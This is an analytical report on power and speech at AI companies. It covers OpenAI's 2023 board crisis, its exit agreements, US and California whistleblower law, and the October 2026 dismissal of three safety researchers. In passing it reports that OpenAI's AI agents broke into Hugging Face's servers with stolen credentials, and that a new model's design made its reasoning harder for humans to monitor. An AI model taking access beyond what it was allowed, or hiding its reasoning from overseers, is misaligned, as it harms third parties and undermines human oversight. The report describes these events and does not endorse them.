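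### Staff power can remove a check

People who want AI companies to be more careful often treat employee influence as a safeguard. In 2018 it was one. In 2023 it defeated the body that OpenAI's founders had set up to overrule commercial interests, and it did so partly because the staff shared those interests through their equity. (Equity also gives a company something to take back from employees who criticise it.)

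Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others, though he said the discussions began with Altman and other insiders and that the board could have ignored him. He opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business during the Maven protest. GeekWire reported that he objected because of her ties to a competitor. He mostly proposed general business leaders, explaining, "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

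The employees may still have been right. They had good reason to doubt directors who would not explain themselves, and a board that acts on second-hand evidence can also do a lot of damage. But the outcome didn't depend on whether the board's concerns were justified, because the staff could have forced the same result without reading the memo, even if it had been accurate in every detail.

The result may also be harder to undo than the weapons pledge the Maven petitioners won, which Google's management later withdrew. OpenAI's staff changed who sat on the board, and Altman was still chief executive three years later.

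### What the threat rested on, and whether AI weakens it

OpenAI's employees had rare skills and could leave almost at once. A company can replace 20 researchers over a year, but not 700 people in a week while customers depend on its products. A rival was also ready to hire all the employees together, so no one had to worry about leaving alone. And they were few enough to organise over a weekend, whereas OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees and Google has many times more.

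Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible by offering them jobs, because it wanted their work to continue. Staff who threaten to leave unless their company slows down may find other employers just as eager to hire them, but those employers will mostly want them to build the same thing.

Automation could weaken employees' leverage, because a walkout does less harm to a company if AI systems can carry on the work. Some evidence suggests that even the scarcest skills are becoming easier to replace. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors had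 become a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

DeepMind had sounded more cautious in October, reporting no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If everyone left, at most about an eighth of the changes could continue as before, and probably fewer, since people also decide what to work on. The lab's reported anxiety about losing researchers suggests that its managers don't yet think they can do without them.

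The 88% figure probably overstates the power of a partial walkout. Steering an AI system can take much less time than writing the code, so the people who stayed might cover for many of those who left. Employees' bargaining power depends on how many people the company needs to keep going. If that number falls from several hundred to a few dozen, those few dozen may become more powerful than any employee was in 2023, while everyone else's threat to resign loses most of its effect. Management would also have far fewer people to win over with equity.

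## OpenAI's exit agreements and the law on AI whistleblowers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. His exit papers included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity if he didn't sign. He refused, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

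An agreement like this does much more than protect secrets. The Institute for Law & AI, in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, explains that OpenAI's terms would have stopped former employees from criticising it even on the basis of publicly known facts. A researcher who called a released chatbot unsafe could have broken the agreement without revealing anything confidential. Leaving a company normally makes it easier to speak, and the agreement took most of that freedom away. (The lifetime clause that Sofia Liguori publicised at Google DeepMind in 2026 had much the same effect.)

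Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024. The agreements forbade signatories to reveal that they had been asked to sign one, which helps explain why so few outsiders had heard of them. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it to do so and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days the company apologised, told former employees it would not enforce the agreements and promised to leave such terms out of future contracts.

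The clause may have done harm even if nobody lost any equity, because a company never has to carry out a threat if everyone signs. KKC, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that some of its anonymous clients gave up their equity so that they could speak. OpenAI changed its policy because of bad publicity, without an order from a court or regulator, and Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on the change when he refused to sign.

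### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

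1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. To give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may also raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets.
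4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other processes had failed. The first would have required very little of OpenAI, which had already conceded most of it.

In a complaint that became public in July 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers also argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements broke an SEC rule against obstructing people who want to report securities violations. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators, though OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such reports. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, also wrote to Altman about the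 agreements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The SEC's rule was one of the few under which OpenAI's exit agreements could themselves be illegal, so people could complain to the SEC before OpenAI tried to enforce them.

### What existing law protects

The United States, unlike the European Union, has no general whistleblower law covering private employees. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railways and food processing, sometimes after a disaster. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the fraud at Enron, an energy company, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. It has passed nothing comparable for AI, so an employee at an AI company has to work out which of several laws might apply. The table compares four of these laws with the main federal proposal.

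| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | A violation of any law or regulation | Government, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem | Lawsuit for losses |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Mainly employees of publicly traded companies | Fraud against shareholders, or a breach of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors | Reinstatement, back pay and other losses |
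| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone with information for the SEC | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | The SEC can penalise whoever obstructs the report |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks | A danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, people in the company with authority | Court order and legal fees, but no express right to compensation |
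| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and paid contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", or a security lapse that could expose an advanced system to theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people in the company with authority | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal fees |

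None of the five protects an employee who goes to a journalist or speaks publicly, so even if all of them had been in force in 2024, they would not have met the fourth request of the "Right to Warn" signatories.

An example from the Institute for Law & AI shows how the California laws work. A safety tester finds that a model, with a little coaxing, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and she wants to tell the government. Section 1102.5 covers most people who build frontier models, because they work in California, and it also protects reports made inside the company. But it applies only if she has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law, and until 2026 releasing the model might not have broken one.

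SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would probably protect her, because assessing such risks is her job and a biological weapon could easily kill more than 50 people. It would not protect a product engineer who saw the same test results, because product engineers aren't covered employees. Nor would it protect her if the model gave expert help with conventional explosives instead, because that danger falls outside the kinds of catastrophe the law lists, however many people a bomb might kill.

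The engineer may have another route to protection. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company violated its framework by releasing the model, it broke the law, and section 1102.5 protects any California employee who reports that, including those whom SB 53's own whistleblower clauses don't cover.

How much the law helps employees depends on how precisely companies write their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn mainly from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. An employee would struggle to show that a company had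 broken such a vague promise.

Two whistleblower lawyers criticise SB 53 in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). They argue that it doesn't cover most people who work at AI companies, or harms such as biased hiring software. It also doesn't expressly let whistleblowers recover lost income or compensation for distress, as other California laws do. An employee who wins might therefore recover her legal fees but not her lost salary, unless she can also use section 1102.5. SB 53 voids confidentiality agreements only for reports to the recipients in the table, so the lawyers overstate its effect when they credit it with stopping companies from using such agreements to bar employees from speaking publicly.

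The two securities laws help when a safety problem is also a problem for investors. OpenAI was a private company in 2024, so its employees generally couldn't use Sarbanes-Oxley. Google's employees could, because its parent company is publicly traded. Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies too. The National Whistleblower Center notes in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI employees may have protection under Dodd-Frank if a company breaks securities law while marketing its technology or seeking investment. For example, a company might tell investors that a model had passed safety tests it had failed. But the researcher who ran the tests may not know that the company said this.

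Some states protect employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues write that state laws generally cover only reports of violations, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois is also an exception, since a statute there, as the Institute for Law & AI describes it, protects any employee who reports in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Neither state's law helps most frontier AI researchers, because they work in California.

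### The federal proposal

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and two more senators from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025). Twenty-two organisations signed a letter of support.

The bill has no computing or revenue threshold, so it would cover reports about AI at a hospital or a bank as well as at OpenAI. It excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. Its central phrase, "substantial and specific danger", comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not read those words as requiring a catastrophe. A model that might lead a few teenagers to harm themselves could plausibly qualify as such a danger, though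 it would fall far short of SB 53's threshold.

But they slightly overstate the bill's protection when they say it covers people who disclose such a danger. The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. If an employee raises the alarm while the company is still investigating, its lawyers could argue that it hadn't yet failed to respond. It helps that the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company had failed, but the people most useful to a regulator are often those who report early. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, also told Transformer that unusual risks, such as AI systems that are very good at persuasion, might not clearly fall under headings such as public health.

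An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not issued a final decision after 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill's burden of proof comes from the law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

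That rule matters because a company can nearly always offer another explanation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. Under the bill, if she could show that she had made a protected report and that it played some part in her dismissal, most of the burden of proof would fall on OpenAI.

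Congress hasn't passed the bill. The U.S. Senate's record (2025) shows that it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, lists both the Senate and House versions as pending. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that legislators often try to attach other measures to because Congress passes it every year. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the amendment. It is unclear what happened to the amendment after that, and nothing indicates that it has become law.

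Two other proposals from mid-2026 are easy to confuse with the amendment. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes provisions for protected disclosures in a House draft of the defence bill, but these concern AI incidents at the Defense Department. Obernolte's office published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much wider bill on frontier AI that includes a section against retaliation.

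### What 30 earlier cases show

Legislators who want more whistleblowers to come forward need to know what encourages or deters them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers picked at random from lists of notable cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each one, Beri and Baker recorded 58 details about the person, the organisation and the report, mostly from interviews and newspaper articles.

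Beri and Baker found that 17 of the 30 people definitely suffered retaliation. Another three may have, but the evidence was missing, so the retaliation rate is between 57% and 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Acted at least partly for moral reasons | At least 87% |
| Had a possible financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
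| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is seriously limited, because the lists contain people who spoke up, had some success and became well known. If 1,000 employees discovered wrongdoing, 900 might keep quiet, 90 might report it without result and 10 might end up in the newspapers. A study of the 10 could describe them in detail, but it couldn't show what made them different from the 900. The researchers tried to compensate by noting what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but that evidence was too sparse to publish.

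The retaliation figure therefore doesn't measure the risk an AI researcher would face. It could be too high, since a vindictive employer makes a better news story, or too low, if the people with the most to fear said nothing. The low figure for anonymity is even less informative, because someone who stays anonymous is much less likely to become famous. The employers were also unlike AI laboratories. Over 40% of the cases involved government bodies, and the median organisation had about 38,000 employees by the study's estimate, more than eight times as many as OpenAI.

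An earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that moral motives mattered most, even though they stood to receive 15–25% of whatever the government recovered. Another study found the same shift from internal to external reporting.

Beri and Baker recommend that a government office for AI whistleblowers accept anonymous tips, advise people before they report, and have enough staff to investigate. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say a team of only 30 to 50 people has to sift through those tips.

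Beri and Baker also recommend rewards for whistleblowers. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI. Only four of the 30 people in their cases used a legal process that could have paid them, so the cases offer little evidence for rewards. The argument is based mainly on economic theory and experiments.

Such rewards might be too small to matter under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. If California paid rewards at the SEC's top rate, the whistleblower would get at most $300,000 from one such fine, much less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. If the company's dangerous conduct broke no law, there would be no fine and therefore no reward. Beri and Baker recognise part of this problem and say penalties must be high enough to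 outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.

### Three gaps in the federal bill

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but argue that it leaves out some of the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. The article comes from campaigners, as co-author Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people at frontier developers. Their criticisms are mostly correct when checked against the bill's text.

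They first object that the bill helps people only after they have spoken up. Under the bill, no contract can waive a whistleblower's rights, so a company couldn't use an exit agreement to defeat a protected report. But the bill doesn't penalize the company for writing such an agreement. Someone who reads a frightening contract without a lawyer may never learn that part of it is void. A Government Accountability Office report in March 2026 found that, for this reason, sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable.

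SEC Rule 21F-17 makes a silencing agreement itself a violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Companies still write such agreements, but the penalties give their lawyers a reason to check the wording. SB 53 also goes further than the federal bill by forbidding frontier developers to enter into contracts that block a covered employee's protected reports.

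Kokotajlo's case shows how large this gap is. The bill forbids retaliation against someone for providing information or assisting an investigation, but OpenAI threatened his equity because he wouldn't sign a contract, which isn't on the bill's list of protected acts. If he had signed, the bill would have preserved his right to go to a regulator or Congress, but not to the public, whom he most wanted to warn.

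The second gap is that the bill leaves out people the company doesn't pay, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work. Frontier developers rely partly on outside researchers to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Some are unpaid academics, and a company can respond to an unwelcome finding by suspending their accounts. The 2025 text already covers paid contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence-bill version with adding contractors. In California, the version of SB 53 that the Institute for Law & AI analysed covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the legislature narrowed the class of protected people before passing it.

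This gap seems less serious than the first, since an outside tester who loses access usually still has an income. It is also harder to close. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off, so a court would have to decide whether the company was enforcing its rules or punishing a critic. But outsiders sometimes find what insiders won't report. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, was one of the few outsiders in Beri and Baker's sample. The SEC's whistleblower programme already rewards outsiders.

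Third, the bill doesn't mention equity. Employees of a private company usually depend on tender offers to sell their shares, and the company controls who may take part. A hypothetical engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds $2 million in vested equity. If her company dismisses her for a protected report and cancels the equity, and she is out of work for a year, she loses $2.3 million. Double back pay gives her $600,000. If the court also compensates her for the equity, she receives $2.6 million. If it decides that the value of a private company's shares is too speculative, she ends up $1.7 million worse off.

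A whistleblower whose company took back her shares would have a good argument that the bill forbids it. The bill prohibits discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or post-employment, which seems broad enough to cover taking back shares. It also allows "any other appropriate remedy", so a court could order the company to return the shares without deciding what they were worth. But she might wait years for a ruling, and the company could use that uncertainty in negotiations with her. Sayidali and colleagues propose a simple addition to the bill, a sentence that would name equity clawback as a form of retaliation.

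### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosure can also be dangerous. An employee who published the details of how a model helped design a pathogen, to prove that the risk was real, might help someone make it.

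Whistleblowers can also raise false alarms. A researcher may report a bad test result without knowing that colleagues have already fixed the problem, and investigating the report takes time from people who could be working on a real danger. Beri and Baker reply that compliance depends on how often false reports succeed, not on how many are submitted, because firms would have less reason to obey the rules if regulators often punished innocent companies. This answers the worry about wrongful penalties, but investigating false reports could still take considerable time for a small office with few people who understand frontier models.

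These are good reasons to control where reports go. A secure government office could receive technical details without passing them to competitors or attackers. The Institute for Law & AI and Beri and Baker both favour some kind of dedicated channel. But these reasons don't justify the agreement OpenAI gave Kokotajlo, which covered even criticism that revealed no secrets.

Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. That gap may weaken the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would protect only a "lawful act" of providing information. A company could argue that an engineer who gave secret test results about a legal but dangerous model to the government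 had acted unlawfully and so lost her protection. A court might reject this argument because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle the point by extending the immunity to reports the bill protects.

### Companies' own reporting channels

A company can avoid most of these problems if employees report dangers internally and managers deal with them. Internal reports keep secrets inside the company and reach people who can fix the model. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers went to someone in their own organisation first. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them tried an official channel before approaching the press or legislators.

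OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer describes the policy as quite general, with little detail about how the company would protect people who use it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute, so an employee who suspects that management has broken the law might reasonably hesitate to report it.

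Other companies have been less open. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, while Alphabet and Meta did not answer questions about theirs. Koch said an AI company, which he didn't name, had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish these policies.

Many companies may also have nobody independent to receive a report. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study assessed what companies had written down, so some may have better arrangements in practice.

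SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. Doubt that anyone will act was among the most common deterrents in Beri and Baker's cases, and the updates could reduce it. Koch also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had not agreed to do so by December 2025, so its employees have little evidence about whether the channel works.

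## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers say they worked within OpenAI's norms, which included talking to outside evaluators, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and no court has examined it, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. They can still work out what the three would have to prove if they sued for retaliation, and the law seems to protect the researchers less than one might expect.

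### The leak inquiry

Korbak and Balesni had spent part of the summer investigating how OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. Korbak was the technical point of contact for both groups. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined "pacing", the term AI company employees used in their July petition.

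According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the three co-authored a paper in July 2025 that described reading a model's chain of thought for signs of dangerous behaviour as useful but possibly fragile. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published an article about the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Korbak had been studying why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, so the company had an obvious reason to question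 him, but that isn't evidence that he talked to a reporter. All three deny being the source. They say the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs.

Later in September, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The Journal reported that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI hadn't approved the messaging app for work, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company was also worried about secrecy more broadly, because the authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

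California generally forbids employers from asking for employees' personal messages. It allows requests for messages that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and OpenAI would presumably rely on that exception.

### What each side says

The three published their account on 8 October in posts on X and a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

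| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
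| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak says he got no details and nothing in writing. He also says a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

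OpenAI first said publicly that the three researchers had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

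These explanations are compatible, since "accessing" would cover Wang's email and "handling" could cover the chats with Greenblatt. But none of them identifies a document, a date or a rule. OpenAI may have good reasons to be vague in public, since details could reveal the information it wants to protect. That doesn't explain why it would refuse to give Korbak the details in private, if his account is accurate.

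The letter went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which the three said were responsible for overseeing safety at the company. They asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They also asked it not to make its models harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. By late October, OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors, EconoTimes reported.

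On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that their letter called the three "apparent whistleblowers". They set a deadline of 13 November, but it is unclear whether OpenAI answered. Nothing indicates that the oversight bodies have replied publicly, that OpenAI has issued new rules on outside contacts, or that any of the three has sued.

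### Whether anyone made a protected report

"Apparent whistleblowers" is a political description, and a court would apply a narrower test. The analysis below applies California law to the public facts. It doesn't predict a verdict, because internal emails or testimony could completely change its conclusions.

An employee who sues under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code must show that she made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew of or suspected it, that the employer took adverse action against her, and that the disclosure contributed to that action. Adverse action is easy to show here, since OpenAI dismissed all three researchers. Knowledge would be fairly easy to show for anything they told their managers. The law covers employees whom the employer only suspects of making a report, but the suspected report must be to a protected recipient, so a suspicion that they had leaked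 to The Information or to Greenblatt wouldn't count.

The protected disclosure is the difficult part, and the difficulty is different for each researcher.

Korbak probably had the kind of information that section 1102.5 covers, because an employee could reasonably believe that OpenAI's agents broke a computer-crime law when they used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers. The section protects disclosures even when making them is part of an employee's job, as talking to METR was for Korbak. But METR isn't a government agency, it had no authority over Korbak, and its staff aren't OpenAI employees.

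Korbak's lawyers could argue that OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, so telling METR was like telling the company's own investigators. A court might sympathise, but the statute refers to "another employee" with authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR's independence, which makes its findings credible to outsiders, also makes it harder to treat METR as part of OpenAI. The promised employee-like access might help a future researcher who talks to an evaluator working inside the company. If a state agency had run the same investigation, the law would have protected Korbak for giving it the same information.

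Balesni spoke to more suitable people, but what he told them may not qualify for whistleblower protection. He says he discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with board members and top executives, who have the authority the law requires. But proposing that companies agree on limits isn't the same as reporting that someone has broken the law. He would be in a stronger position if he had told them that a less monitorable model would violate OpenAI's published safety framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow. A warning that a particular model posed a catastrophic danger might also qualify under SB 53, since assessing such risks seems to have been part of his job. The letter doesn't mention him giving either warning.

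Wang seems to have the weakest claim to a protected disclosure. She reported the email to the executive and to the IT department, but she was reporting a mishap, not a breach of the law or a danger to the public. Her advocacy of pacing was an argument about policy. Another California law forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activities. It might fit her case better if she could show that OpenAI dismissed her for advocating pacing.

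The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change some of this, because it can protect reports of conduct that broke no law. Balesni's discussions with executives could qualify if he warned them of a "substantial and specific danger" and they did too little about it. The Act doesn't protect reports to private evaluators either, so Korbak would need to show that he had also raised his concerns with an official or with someone in authority at OpenAI. The Act also wouldn't help much with Wang's email.

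### The burden of proof

If one of the three did make a protected report, section 1102.6 of the Labor Code tests causation in the same two stages as the federal bill. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if other factors mattered more. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons.

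The California Supreme Court confirmed this test in 2022, in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, an employee of a paint company. He had reported that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the company wouldn't have to buy it back from a shop. The company said it dismissed him for poor sales. A lower court required Lawson to show that this reason was a pretext, but the Supreme Court held that he didn't have to, so an employee can win even when the employer's stated reason is true.

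Suppose a jury thinks it 60% likely that a researcher's protected report contributed to her dismissal, and 65% likely that OpenAI would have dismissed her over her Signal chats anyway. (Real juries don't calculate like this.) OpenAI would win if it only had to show that it would more likely than not have dismissed her anyway. Under section 1102.6 it would probably lose, because it has to show this by clear and convincing evidence, which requires a high probability, and 65% is probably too low.

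California law also presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of protected activity is retaliatory, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. For the three researchers, the 90 days before their dismissal began in early July and include the whole Hugging Face investigation. The presumption applies only if their activity was protected.

Korbak's best evidence on causation could work against him. He says OpenAI told him directly that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. This would be close to an admission if METR were a protected recipient, but it probably isn't, which would make the stated reason one that the whistleblower law allows. Balesni faces the same problem. He also says he understood that senior people supported his work on monitorability, which makes it less likely that they dismissed him for discussing it with them. He might reply that they changed their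 minds once the work became inconvenient.

The most useful evidence for Wang would be how OpenAI treats other employees who open an email by mistake. If they usually get a reminder from the IT department, her dismissal looks suspicious. OpenAI might answer that she did more than open one email, but at the second stage it would have to prove that.

### Mixed motives

The burden of proof matters most when an employer may have had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for a dismissal. The senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 may be another example. She had opposed AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to the radio station KFGO, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, and she called the accusation "absolutely false".

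Her objection would be protected under section 1102.5 if she had told managers that the product might break a law, such as one against giving sexual material to children. If she had only said that the product was unwise, her objection probably would not be protected. If a court found that her objection was protected and was a factor in the dismissal, it would then ask whether OpenAI would have dismissed her anyway. Employers have a legal duty to deal with discrimination, so alleged discrimination is potentially a strong independent reason for dismissal. OpenAI would need to show that it investigated properly and would have dismissed another executive for the same conduct. It would also matter whether the colleague complained before or after she opposed the product.

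An earlier OpenAI case shows why the severity of the punishment matters. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, a 2024 commentary on the affair, reports that he also said the company told him a memo he had written about security was the reason it was "a firing and not a warning". If his account is accurate and the memo was protected, section 1102.6 would have required OpenAI to prove that it would have dismissed him for the document alone. That would have been very difficult, because by his account OpenAI would only have warned him if he hadn't written the memo.

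OpenAI could still cite Aschenbrenner's dismissal in its defence against Korbak or Balesni, as evidence that it dismisses people for sharing documents whether or not they criticise it on safety. Korbak and Balesni could cite it as evidence that the company uses its information rules to get rid of critics. Both arguments are possible because Aschenbrenner, too, was accused of a leak and was critical of the company.

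### Why a lawful reason is hard to disprove

The rule in section 1102.6 favors employees, but its second stage applies only if they have made a protected report. If an at-will employee has not made one, a company can dismiss him for talking to METR too often, or because it honestly but wrongly believes he leaked a secret.

Even when the burden shifts, the company has most of the evidence. It wrote the policies, ran the investigation and knows how it treated other employees. Rules about sensitive information are also so broad that many people who work closely with outsiders probably break one at some point, so a manager who wants to remove a critic could find a real violation. But an employee who carelessly shared secrets could just as easily claim the dismissal was punishment for caring about safety, and OpenAI's critics should take that possibility seriously. Disappearing messages make the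 truth harder to establish because they may have contained evidence that would clear the researchers or confirm the company's suspicions.

A duty to give written reasons at the time of dismissal would help somewhat. OpenAI would have had to say which rule each researcher had allegedly broken, and a court could compare that explanation with any it gave later. The three might still have disputed the reasons, but they would have known what the allegations were.

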